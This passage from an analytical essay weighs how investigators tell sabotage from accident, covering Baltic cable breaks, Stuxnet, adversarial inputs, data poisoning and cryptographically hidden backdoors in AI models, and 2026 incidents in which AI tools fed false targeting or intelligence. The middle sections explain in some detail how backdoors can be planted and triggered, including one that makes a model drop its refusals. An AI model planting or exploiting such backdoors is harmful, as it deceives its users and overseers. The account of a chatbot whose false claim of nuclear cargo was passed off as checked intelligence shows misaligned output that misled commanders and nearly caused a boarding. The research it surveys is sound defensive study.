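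In August 2024 the South China Morning Post reported that an internal Chinese investigation had found that the ship caused the damage accidentally, in a severe storm. China therefore accepted the physical findings and disputed only the suspicion that the damage was deliberate. Estonia's defence minister, Hanno Pevkur, said he found it hard to understand how a captain could fail to notice a dragging anchor for so long. In May 2025 prosecutors in Hong Kong charged the captain with criminal damage. That offence covers recklessness as well as intention, so he could be convicted without having meant to break the pipeline.

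Finland boarded the next ship in time to investigate. On 25 December 2024 the Eagle S, a Cook Islands-flagged tanker carrying Russian petrol, dragged its anchor for about 90 km across the Gulf of Finland, cutting four data cables and the Estlink 2 power cable between Finland and Estonia. The Finns directed the ship into their waters, boarded it by helicopter and recovered the anchor. They could question the crew and examine the ship for as long as they liked.

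Prosecutors charged the captain and two officers with aggravated criminal mischief and aggravated interference with communications over damage that cost the cables' owners at least €60 million to repair. The three men denied the charges and called the damage an accident at sea. In October 2025 the Helsinki District Court dismissed the case because the damage had happened outside Finnish territorial waters. Under the law of the sea, only the flag state or a sailor's own country may prosecute over a collision or other "incident of navigation". Finland had much better evidence than Sweden did in the Yi Peng 3 case, but its court neither convicted nor acquitted anyone. Prosecutors appealed.

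Three such incidents in 15 months looked to many people like a campaign. The Swedish National China Centre thought several factors suggested sabotage by the Yi Peng 3 but did not rule out an accident. However, cables break 150 to 200 times a year worldwide, mostly because of fishing gear and anchors. Sanctions have also brought more old and badly maintained tankers into the Baltic, so careless crews could have caused a cluster of breaks. The Washington Post reported in January 2025 that American and European intelligence officials increasingly thought the cable breaks were accidents. Those officials may have had intercepted messages that the accident investigators never saw, but they did not publish any.

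### What forensics could prove

Stuxnet's code proved that somebody intended the damage but did not identify the attacker. In the Baltic, a furrow, a bent anchor or a scrape on a pipe identified the ship, but an anchor dropped deliberately can leave the same furrow as one that fell because its fastening was loose. In the Vezhen case, evidence from aboard the ship was the main basis for telling the two apart.

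### What deniability gains a state, and what it costs

A deniable operation is a hostile act arranged so that the state behind it can plausibly deny responsibility. Its most obvious benefit is time. Stuxnet ran undetected for about three years, and Iran spent part of that time looking for faults in its own equipment. Deniability also makes retaliation harder to justify and gives the victim a way to avoid it. Ahmadinejad could call the damage limited and did not have to explain why Iran had not responded to an act of war.

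A state that wants its sabotage to look like breakdown has to limit the damage. If every centrifuge at Natanz had failed in one night, nobody would have blamed faulty parts. Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011) reports that the attack destroyed about 1,000 of 9,000 centrifuges and did not stop Iran from stockpiling enriched uranium. Zetter says the purpose was to slow the programme and allow time for negotiations. Secret sabotage can do that, but it can't threaten the victim into making concessions, because the victim doesn't know it is being attacked.

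Deniability may also be temporary. A SentinelOne researcher found fast16 in 2019 and spent years failing to decipher it. He and a colleague then used AI to work out what it did, 21 years after somebody wrote it. If AI makes this kind of analysis easy, states will have to assume that others can decipher their old operations much sooner.

Once sabotage is exposed, it affects how the victim interprets real accidents. Zetter writes that after Stuxnet, Iranian engineers suspected sabotage whenever they had a glitch. That suspicion slowed them down, which suited the attackers. In a crisis it could be dangerous, because Iran might mistake an accidental explosion at a nuclear site for the start of a war. The United States or Israel would then have to persuade Iran that the explosion was not an attack, after refusing for years to admit to earlier sabotage.

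Concealment can also harm the innocent. If the Yi Peng 3 lost its anchor by accident, an early look at its black box might have cleared the ship as quickly as Sweden cleared the Vezhen. By controlling the inspection, China protected its authority over its own ships but left the crew under suspicion. The crew may have preferred that, since a captain who had only been careless would also have had good reason to keep the police away from his records. In January 2025, without waiting to learn whether the damage was accidental, NATO began sending frigates, aircraft and naval drones to guard the Baltic cables. These patrols could deter a saboteur or warn a careless captain that his anchor was down.

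## Experiments on poisoned data and altered inputs

Researchers worked out the purpose of Stuxnet and fast16 by reading their code. They can't read a neural network this way, so when an AI system makes a harmful mistake, investigators need other evidence that somebody caused it.

An attacker can give a neural network altered inputs, called adversarial inputs, while it is in use. Data poisoning happens earlier and corrupts the data from which the network learns, often to plant a backdoor that stays hidden until its trigger appears. Researchers have tested both kinds of attack, mostly in laboratories, and their results suggest what an investigator could prove after an incident.

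### Why a small change can fool an image classifier

An image classifier calculates a score from the brightness of every pixel. Suppose a very simple one separates patrol boats from waves in pictures of 10,000 pixels. It multiplies each pixel's brightness, from 0 to 255, by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and reports a boat if the score is above zero. One picture scores 40, so the classifier reports a boat.

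If random noise raises or lowers every pixel by one, most of the effects cancel out and the score typically moves by about 1. An attacker who knows the weights can instead change every pixel by one in whichever direction lowers the score. The effects then add up, and the score falls by 10,000 × 0.01 = 100, to −60. The classifier now labels the image a wave, although a person would see no difference.

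Real networks are more complicated, but small changes to any one picture affect them in roughly this way. Careful training can't completely remove the weakness. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) cites mathematical work showing that random inputs with many features are very likely to lie near the boundary between a classifier's categories.

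In this example, an investigator who had both pictures and the classifier could prove tampering. All 10,000 changes lowered the score, which would practically never happen by chance. But a drone's camera records only one version of a scene, so there may be no unaltered picture for comparison.

### RAND's tests with a Jeep, radar and speech

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022) examines whether such attacks would work against American military systems. The RAND team imagined an enemy hiding a valuable target from AI that searches camera images, radar images and intercepted signals.

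The team first tested how much an attacker needs to know, using a classifier that labelled 73% of small photographs correctly. Attackers with a full copy of the classifier could cut its accuracy to 8%. Attackers who had neither the classifier nor its training data, and who guessed its design wrongly, still cut its accuracy to 18% by building a substitute to practise on. A successful attack is therefore poor evidence that somebody stole the model or had help from an insider.

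The researchers then drove a Jeep around a remote site and filmed it with a drone from up to 400 feet. They attached printed patterns, called patches, to the Jeep or laid them along its route. They had designed the patches with complete knowledge of the three AI models used to detect the Jeep. When they added patches to images digitally, the models detected almost nothing. In the real footage, the patches stopped working above about 100 feet because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. Zhang and colleagues estimate that at realistic military distances a patch would have to be at least as big as a football field.

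They also calculate that a patch that worked on 99% of video frames would still let the AI identify a moving vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds. That assumes the errors in successive frames are independent, but these frames are nearly identical, so the errors would probably come in long runs and the vehicle might stay hidden for longer.

One of the models often mistook the Jeep for a building even without a patch, so an investigator who had only the wrong label could not tell whether anybody had caused it. A recovered patch would be much better evidence, though it wouldn't show who had put it there. Investigators could test it on the model, and a pattern calculated to fool a model has few innocent uses.

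In the tests on speech, crude methods worked better than sophisticated ones. A system identified speakers correctly 82% of the time on clean Mandarin recordings. Accuracy fell to 70% with a carefully calculated, barely audible alteration, 56% with added static, and 32% with a lower sampling rate. The comparison is a little unfair because the calculated alteration was designed to fool transcription software, which it did very reliably in digital tests. But it stopped working when the team played it into a microphone and sent it by radio. Static and poor sampling also occur in faulty equipment, so the most practical attacks on speech are also the easiest to mistake for a breakdown.

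The radar tests suggest that investigators need to act quickly. In a simulation, small metal reflectors on vehicles cut a model's detection score from 57 to 32, and retraining brought it back to 56. The model's owner has good reason to retrain as soon as it discovers an attack, but unless it keeps a copy of the old model, nobody can later test what the attack did.

The study covered only attempts to hide objects. It left out attackers who break into a network and change the data directly, and it left out decoys, which make AI see something that isn't there. A decoy that made a merchant ship look like a warship would be more likely to start a fight than hiding an object would. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) argues that, for an attacker with access, ordinary cyber attacks on AI systems are often more practical than mathematical ones. It also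 warns that attacks from academic papers may fail in real-world conditions, but it cites the RAND study for this, so the warning is not independent evidence. Investigators should probably look for an ordinary intrusion first.

AI systems can also fail in strange ways when nobody has attacked them. Zhang and colleagues describe the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. In the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, the software changed its classification of her at least six times. With each change it discarded the record of her movements, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. Federal investigators could reconstruct this second by second from the car's data, but a foreign government with only a video of the crash might well have suspected sabotage.

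### 250 poisoned documents

An attacker can poison data years before an incident and from another continent, because developers train language models on text from the public web. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch to find out how many poisoned documents an attack would require (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025). The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. The largest was trained on about 260 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words.

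The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. A model with the backdoor would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. The researchers chose this harmless behaviour because they could measure it without training the model further.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked reliably with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained 420,000 tokens, about one in every 620,000 in the largest model's training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the training text. At 0.1%, that would have meant 260 million tokens for the largest model.

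When an attack needs only 250 web pages, the culprit is harder to find, because a government, a criminal or a student could publish that many. The pages would still be good evidence of intent. An investigator who knew the trigger could search the training text for it, and 250 documents with the same odd phrase followed by nonsense are very unlikely to be there by accident.

Investigators who don't know the trigger can't search the training data for it, and a close guess may not help. In a related experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, but similar-looking phrases did not. The input that set off the incident is therefore crucial evidence, and it is lost if the system doesn't record its inputs. Even knowing the trigger may not be enough, because Souly and colleagues mention another method in which the prompt that activates the behaviour never appears in the training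 data.

The researchers did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor. Making a drone ignore one country's boats would be more complex than making a model produce gibberish, and might take more poisoned examples. The researchers also did not train any model larger than 13 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards.

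The researchers planted a more dangerous behaviour during fine-tuning, a later stage of training that uses much less data. The model refused harmful requests unless they included the trigger. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. Developers often get fine-tuning data from contractors, so an investigator would have fewer suspects than if the data came from the public web.

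### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that testing a model before using it cannot reveal some backdoors. The attacker they consider is the firm that trains the model, which could be a contractor building vision software for a navy. The firm delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key that lets it slightly alter any input to get the answer it wants.

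Their first method uses a digital signature, the technique that lets a computer check that a software update really comes from its maker. The maker signs the update with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature, but without the key nobody can feasibly produce a valid one. The firm adds such a check to the classifier:

- if the input contains a valid signature, give the answer the firm wants
- otherwise, give the ordinary classifier's answer

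The signature could be hidden in tiny variations in the brightness of a picture's pixels. Ordinary pictures practically never contain a valid signature by chance, so the classifier is as accurate as before.

If a tester could efficiently find a picture on which the altered classifier and the honest one disagree, the tester would have forged a signature without the key, because any such picture must contain a valid signature. If forgery is infeasible, finding the picture must be infeasible too. "Efficiently" means in time that does not grow explosively with the size of the problem. A tester with unlimited time could try every possible picture. The proof also assumes that some calculations are easy to do but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved this, but much of modern cryptography depends on it.

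An investigator who can inspect the network's internals may find the signature check. A vision system has no legitimate need for one, so its presence would be strong evidence of intent.

The second method hides the backdoor even from a tester who has the training data and every value in the network. It applies to a simple type of network with one layer of randomly chosen weights. Each unit in that layer calculates

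cos(2π(g·x + b))

where x is the input, g is a list of random weights and b is a random shift. The network then combines the units' results and answers yes or no depending on whether the total is positive. The firm trains the network exactly as instructed but chooses the "random" weights so that, for a secret list of numbers k, g·k is always close to a whole number plus a half. Adding k to the input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. This reverses its sign, because cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, and so the final answer is reversed too. Without k, telling these weights from honest ones is at least as hard as certain mathematical problems that cryptographers believe no efficient method can solve.

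The first method works on any classifier, but the proof for the second covers only certain simple networks, not the large ones behind modern language models. Neither proof covers an outsider who can only poison data, and Goldwasser and colleagues think poisoning would probably leave detectable traces. A signature also has to reach the model intact, and the noise in a real camera might destroy it. Adding noise to inputs can disable a backdoor for the same reason, although a firm that expects this can design around it. The result is probably more worrying for software that analyses satellite images sent as files than for a drone filming the sea.

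A backdoor that nobody could have found in advance may still be provable after someone uses it. With the second method, an investigator who recovers the original and altered inputs can subtract the first from the second to get k, then show that adding k to other inputs also reverses their answers. The key can't be recovered this way with the signature method, but the investigator could replay the recorded input and show that it changes the answer.

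### What a clean test is worth

Suppose the drone's owner tests its vision model after the collision in the strait and finds no backdoor. If the test cannot detect the kind of backdoor a capable enemy would use, a clean result is equally likely with or without one. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the result should not change anyone's estimate. The table below uses the same method as the earlier calculation about apologies and opened records, and assumes the test gives a false alarm for 2% of models without a backdoor.

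| Share of backdoors the test catches | Probability of a backdoor after a clean result, starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 50% |
| 50% | 5% | 34% |
| 90% | 1% | 9% |

These figures are invented, but real tests have failed this badly. In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) tried Neural Cleanse, a tool that searches for hidden triggers, on models in which they had planted backdoors. It worked well when the trigger was a simple mark such as a yellow square, but found nothing in face-recognition models whose trigger was a pair of eyeglasses. A state could also test its backdoor against the available tools before using it, so a test that catches 90% of known backdoors may catch hardly any of that state's.

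A test that finds no backdoor therefore can't prove that an innocent owner's supplier didn't plant one. It also can't disprove a guilty owner's false claim that a backdoor exists. If the navy's leadership had ordered the ramming, it could still say that a foreign power had corrupted the vision model.

Finding a trigger may not prove that somebody planted it. If most of the training photographs of one person showed him in glasses, a model could learn to identify him by the glasses without anyone intending it. An investigator would need to know how those photographs got into the training data.

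### Tracing the poison after an attack

After an attack, investigators know at least one input that produced the wrong answer. The tracing system built by Shan and colleagues needs that input, the wrong answer, the model and all of its training data. It divides the training examples into two groups by how each affects the model's parameters. It then removes one group's influence from the model and checks how confident the model still is in the wrong answer.

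It measures this by the loss, a number that is low when the model is confident and high when it isn't. If forgetting a group does not increase the loss, the system treats that group as innocent and discards it. In one test, the loss started at 0.09. Forgetting an innocent group lowered it to 0.02, and forgetting the poisoned group raised it to 6.91. The system keeps dividing and discarding until only the examples responsible for the attack are left.

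Across six kinds of attack on image and malware classifiers, at least 98.4% of the examples the system flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples. Attackers who tried to evade the system mostly undermined their own attacks. When they made the poisoned data for a face-recognition model look more like ordinary data, the attack's success rate fell from 99.5% to 28.3%, and 95.9% of the flagged examples were still poisoned.

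Even a low rate of false alarms can be a problem when poison is rare. In one test, 5,000 of the 50,000 training examples were poisoned, and the system found about 4,945 of them but wrongly flagged about 25 clean ones. At that rate, a million examples with only one or two poisoned, roughly the proportion in the largest models of Souly and colleagues, would produce more than 500 false alarms. The real rate might be much lower, since the system stayed accurate against attacks that used less poison. However, Shan and colleagues did not test it on language models. They stress that false alarms could lead to false accusations, which would be especially dangerous between two hostile governments.

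Once the system identifies data, investigators need records of where the data came from. A tamper-evident log of each example's source would help, but it might lead only to an innocent supplier whose server someone had hacked. The model's owner would also have to run the system or give the model and its training data to a third party the owner trusts. A rival government would see only the result, which the owner could invent.

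These results are consistent with the proof that some backdoors are undetectable, because Shan and colleagues assume the attacker can corrupt data but has no other access to training. An investigator therefore has a reasonable chance of tracing data poisoned by an outsider but may learn nothing this way about a dishonest contractor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the buyer could supply the random numbers used in training and demand a mathematical proof that the contractor followed the agreed procedure. Such proofs take far more computing than the training alone and are much harder to use when the buyer depends on the contractor's expertise to design the training.

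More recently, researchers have tried to trace poisoning to a participant as well as to the data. In federated learning, several organisations train a shared model without handing over their own data. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, present what they call the first forensic method for finding the participants who poisoned such a model. Allies training a model together could use this to identify whose contribution was poisoned. They would still need other evidence to tell whether that ally did it deliberately or was hacked.

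### When leaders find that somebody has compromised their AI

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) describes three ways that failures in military AI could make a crisis worse. An operation against a rival's AI might cause unforeseen failures and lead to accidental escalation. An insecure or badly trained system might give leaders false information and cause inadvertent escalation. Leaders might also discover that someone has compromised one of their AI systems, begin to doubt other critical capabilities, and escalate deliberately because they think a war is about to start.

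Suppose technicians find a backdoor in a country's air-defence software during a crisis. Clean tests of the country's other systems would not reassure its leaders much, for the reasons above. If they expect war, they may prefer to strike while their remaining weapons still work. They may also see the backdoor as a sign that their rival is about to attack, although a spy agency could have planted it years earlier as a precaution, or a third party could have planted it as a provocation.

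This scenario is hypothetical. The discovery could instead make leaders more cautious, since a government that doubts its own weapons has less reason to start a war. Much would depend on whether the government could fall back on older systems that don't use AI. If it could, it would lose less by waiting.

CSET recommends using safeguards that detect compromised systems and having humans, rather than AI, interpret an adversary's intent. It also suggests that the United States commit to restraint in operations against AI systems where the risk of escalation is significant. China would find it hard to check whether the United States was keeping this commitment. Chinese engineers might find a backdoor without knowing who had planted it, and they could not rule one out just because they had found none.

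## The Minab school and a Chinese cargo ship in the 2026 Iran war

An AI system can contribute to an international incident without controlling any weapon, if people act on false information that it gave them or failed to correct. This may have happened twice in 2026, during the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February. On the first day, American missiles destroyed a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. That spring, according to CNN, American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship because a chatbot had misidentified its cargo.

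### The strike and its victims

Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School and its grounds during classes. The school stood on land that was once part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force. The fullest account of how it became a target is a Bloomberg investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The investigation relies heavily on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry.

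Reported death tolls differ. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that Minab's general prosecutor gave a final toll of 156 in early April: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, a teacher's unborn child, seven parents, a bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. Bloomberg puts the toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, and Iran's foreign minister said in March that more than 175 people had died.

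A UN fact-finding mission seems to agree with the prosecutor. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission counted at least 178 civilians killed in two American strikes, 22 of them at a sports complex in Lamerd, leaving 156 in Minab. The mission could have taken the figure from Iranian officials, so this may not be independent confirmation.

### How a school stayed on the target list

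The American military had listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility for years. By 2017 walls and new entrances separated the school from the base, and a 2018 satellite image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. According to a New York Times report relayed by The Jerusalem Post, the Defense Intelligence Agency's data therefore still labelled the school building as a military target, and US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used that data to create the coordinates.

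The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, also citing the New York Times, says the targeting staff used satellite images that were about seven years old and did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 image, because images from 2019 should have shown the same playground. Either the military's images were older than reported, or nobody who looked at them recognised a school.

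The UN mission concluded that the United States had acted on unverified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. This explanation and the outdated database could both be true, because a report of a commander there would seem credible to anyone who saw the site still labeled as a Revolutionary Guard facility. But if the mission is right, the database is only part of the explanation, because somebody also misjudged new intelligence.

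There was little time to catch either mistake. The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming assault, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had already cut the Pentagon's civilian-protection staff by roughly 90%, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews were routine but not mandatory, and Bloomberg says it is unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about the school.

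The number of targets alone makes such a mistake likely. The Pentagon told Congress that planners misidentified one target out of more than 900 in the 11-week air campaign of 1999. At the same rate, American planners in 2026 would have misidentified about one target on the first day. 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), citing The Atlantic, says the Pentagon claimed 13,000 targets in the first weeks, which would mean about 14 errors at that rate. The real rate could have been higher or lower, but planners who work far faster have to be far more accurate to make the same number of mistakes.

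### What AI is known to have done

Central Command prepared its targets with the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir that combines more than 150 kinds of data and uses AI to help commanders plan operations. Staff had once taken hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, but with Maven much of that work took several minutes.

According to Bloomberg's sources, the Minab site went into Maven with its old classification and came out among the targets recommended for the first day. The sources also say some Central Command staff relied too much on the software and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why the staff expected this. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

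Judging by these claims, AI probably contributed to the strike on the school by speeding up the work and by giving some staff the false impression that a machine was checking the data. The false label was in the database before Maven processed it, so the AI did not mistake a school for a barracks. No one has shown that an algorithm, rather than a planner using the software, put the school on the first day's list.

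After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these have already caught some anomalies. The additions suggest that the earlier version had a weaker check or none. The new functions still might not have caught the mistake at Minab, because the analyst's note was in a separate system, and software that reads only the main database would have detected no inconsistency in the site's entry.

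All of this comes from anonymous sources, some of whom may prefer to blame a contractor's software for their colleagues' decisions, while Palantir has an incentive to blame the staff. The Pentagon's report could help settle the matter if it includes the record of what Maven displayed and what the staff did next.

### Silence in Washington, certainty in Tehran

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to Bloomberg, but the government did not admit it. President Trump at first suggested that Iran was to blame. In June he cited an investigation and said that "nobody" had attacked the school on purpose. On 14 July he told Fox News that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

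By then the Pentagon's inquiry had been running since March. Officials told Bloomberg that it had been nearly complete for several months, but advisers to Hegseth said they intended to hold the report until after the 3 November congressional elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would require the Pentagon to hand over the report. On 22 November 72news.ru reported that the cause of the strike had still not been given.

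An administration facing an election would have reason to delay a damaging report whether it described a mistake or a crime, so the delay is weak evidence of intent. But it has made the innocent explanation harder to believe. The United States apologised for the Belgrade embassy bombing within a day and sent an envoy with maps about five weeks later. After Minab, the public learned of the evidence for a mistake through leaks that the government would not confirm.

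Iran calls the strike deliberate. On 27 March the UN Human Rights Council held an urgent debate on it at the request of Iran, China and Cuba. Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi described "a calculated, phased assault", according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Urgent debate on the Protection of Children and Educational Institutions* (2026). He argued that attackers who boast of having the most advanced technology and precise weapons could not have hit a school by mistake. China had made a similar argument about Belgrade. Araghchi also pointed to Washington's contradictory statements and threatening language, but he offered no evidence of what the planners knew.

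The UN mission's finding, published in September, falls between the two positions. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It concluded that the planners knew the strike carried a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and recklessly went ahead. This differs from Araghchi's accusation because recklessness does not require an intent to kill the children. A White House spokesperson replied that only the Iranian government had committed war crimes in the conflict, and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility.

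The reliance on Maven complicates the charge of recklessness. An officer who attacks knowing that the data may be wrong is reckless, but one who misses the risk because they wrongly believe that software has checked the data is at most negligent. If Bloomberg's sources are right, Central Command may have had officers of both kinds, along with senior officials who had knowingly removed the human reviewers.

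### Errors of belief and errors of action

Araghchi's argument from precision has the same weakness as China's, because it concerns the weapons, not the targeting data. The UN mission found that the school building was the intended point of impact. A UN expert on education told the March debate that separate precision weapons hit the school and the other buildings in the compound.

Incidents like this one are errors of belief, in which forces correctly carry out an order that is based on a false belief. The strike on the embassy in Belgrade was another. Somebody intended both strikes, so "accident" can describe only the mistaken belief behind each one and the resulting deaths. In an error of action, the weapon does something its commanders did not order, as when interference sent Ukrainian drones into Finland instead of Russia.

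The difference between an error of action and an error of belief affects what each side can prove. After an error of action, the wreck may contain a failed part or a log that doesn't match the orders. The wreck doesn't help in judging intent when the error was one of belief, because a missile aimed at a school by mistake leaves the same crater as one aimed at it on purpose. The relevant evidence is in the accused government's databases and messages and with its staff, and the government has to show that the people involved did not know something.

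It is especially hard for a government to prove that its planners didn't know something when someone else in the same government did. The analyst's 2019 note is embarrassing, but it doesn't show intent if it never reached the planners. If Iran had obtained the note without that explanation, it would have looked like proof that the United States knew it was bombing a school. The United States would then have had to show that two of its own computer systems were not connected.

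The available evidence suggests that the United States hit the Minab school because it mistakenly believed the building was military. The site used to be military, the missiles also hit the military facilities next to it, and killing a school full of children gave the United States no military advantage and did it considerable political harm. Commercial satellite images support the site's history independently of American officials. But the claim that no planner knew the building was a school still depends on those officials, as the similar claim about the Chinese embassy in Belgrade did.

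### The report about the Chinese ship

In the second case, the AI itself seems to have created the false belief. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that CNN published its account on 18 September 2026, citing four anonymous sources. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* describes the sequence of events in some detail.

US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, had intelligence about the manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered it into a chatbot. The chatbot combined it with public sources and classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and concluded that parts for a nuclear weapons programme were on board. The analyst had AI rewrite this conclusion in the usual format of an intelligence report, then sent the report out.

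Commanders treated the report as ordinary intelligence and prepared to intercept the ship. According to Gulf News' *AI-generated report nearly sparked US military action against China*, two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two others said military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the planned boarding, officials examined the report more closely, discovered that the analyst had used a chatbot, and stopped the operation. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

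The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. Readers tend to have some doubt about a chatbot's answer on a screen, but the same claim in the usual format looks as though trained people have already checked it. The officers who reviewed the Belgrade target had a similar problem, because their file did not describe how anyone had found the location. Officials told CNN that the American government has no single standard for checking AI-generated information, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*.

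CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The cargo matters more, because a source would need to know what it was, or at least that it contained nothing nuclear, to call the report "entirely false". Perhaps officials did know and CNN's sources would not say. Or officials may have found only that the chatbot had no basis for its conclusion, which would not prove the claim wrong.

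The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. Central Command did not immediately comment either, according to The Times of Israel's *US nearly raided Chinese ship after AI falsely flagged ‘nuclear’ cargo*. The article quotes no Chinese official, and it is unclear whether Beijing knew of the operation before CNN reported on it. A week after CNN's report, the United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents.

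If CNN's account is accurate, the cancellation is good evidence that the belief was sincere. A government that wanted an excuse to board a Chinese ship would have little reason to recheck that excuse with aircraft in the air, and even less reason to cancel the operation when the excuse proved weak. This evidence would not exist if the boarding had gone ahead.

### What Washington could have shown

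Suppose nobody had rechecked the report. An armed team boards the ship, perhaps injures a sailor who resists, and finds ordinary machine parts. China accuses the United States of inventing the nuclear cargo to interfere with Chinese trade, and Washington replies that a chatbot made a mistake.

The empty hold would prove the accusation wrong, but it would not help Beijing tell a mistake from a pretext, because American forces would find no nuclear components in either case (a likelihood ratio of 1). For Beijing to tell the difference, Washington would have to show where the accusation came from.

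The obvious evidence to offer is the record of the analyst's conversation with the chatbot. A genuine record would include the question, the answer and the time of each, and would show that the false claim appeared hours or days before the boarding. But a chat record is only text, and anyone could write a convincing one in an afternoon. A tamper-evident log would help if somebody outside the American government had received its digest before the boarding, but intelligence agencies have no such arrangement with their rivals. If the chatbot was commercial, the company might have its own copy, but Beijing would probably not regard an American company with military customers as neutral.

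Even a genuine record could mislead. Suppose the chatbot wrongly finds nuclear components in one out of every 50 attempts. An official looking for a pretext could keep asking until it made this error, which would take about 50 attempts on average, and would then have a genuine record of it. A leading question, such as a request to list every way the cargo might serve a weapons programme, could reduce the number of attempts needed. To rule this out, Beijing would need to see every question anyone had asked about the ship, including those that produced harmless answers.

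American engineers could rerun the original question in front of Chinese experts. Chatbots often choose their words partly at random, so the engineers might have to run it many times. If the chatbot made the same mistake in most runs, the American story would become more credible. A fair test would require the same version of the chatbot's model and the same documents it used in the spring, some of which were classified intercepts. The intercepts might reveal which communications the United States could read, possibly including Chinese ones, so even an innocent US government would have a strong reason to refuse.

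Records of how the report passed through the military might be more useful. Hundreds of officers could have received it, and their messages, flight orders and briefing notes would be harder to fabricate than one conversation. Washington might be able to share some of these records with the sensitive parts removed. They would show that the officers who ordered the boarding believed the report, but they would not rule out an unauthorised act by an analyst who knew it was false, or a deception by a senior official who had arranged for the officers to receive it.

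Blaming AI would hurt the administration somewhat. In January 2026 Hegseth launched a strategy to give AI tools to about three million military and civilian staff, and admitting that one of these tools had nearly caused a clash with China would damage that strategy. But the explanation would also protect every official from being accused of lying, so a Chinese analyst could reasonably see it as a convenient excuse.

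The United States could also have claimed that the boarding was lawful even if the ship carried no contraband. The law of naval warfare lets a country at war stop and search neutral merchant ships that it reasonably suspects of carrying contraband to its enemy. It is doubtful that an unchecked chatbot answer counts as grounds for reasonable suspicion, and making this argument would have made the boarding look more deliberate.

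In November 2025 American special operations forces deliberately boarded a ship in the Indian Ocean and seized goods on their way from China to Iran, which they later destroyed. Faucon and Seligman (2025), in *U.S. Forces Raid Ship, Seize Cargo Headed to Iran from China*, report that American officials said the goods could be used in conventional weapons and were going to companies that buy for Iran's missile programme. Beijing would have known that the United States was willing to stop such trade by force, and could have seen the nuclear claim as a stronger justification for the same policy.

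### The precedent of the Yinhe

Chinese officials would also have remembered the Yinhe, a Chinese container ship that the United States accused in July 1993 of carrying thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride to Iran. Both chemicals have civilian uses but can also be used to make chemical weapons. China denied that they were aboard. American warships and aircraft followed the ship, which waited near the Gulf for weeks, unable to unload.

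The two governments finally agreed to an inspection in the Saudi port of Dammam. Saudi and Chinese officials examined the cargo with American experts present, and by 4 September they had established that it contained neither chemical. The United States said it had acted in good faith on its intelligence and refused to apologise. In China, the Yinhe became a well-known example of American bullying.

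If the United States had boarded the Chinese ship in 2026, it would have repeated its mistake of 1993, when it wrongly accused another Chinese ship of carrying materials for weapons of mass destruction. The 1993 mistake did not involve a chatbot, so a Chinese official might well have concluded that AI was just the latest excuse for the same kind of error.

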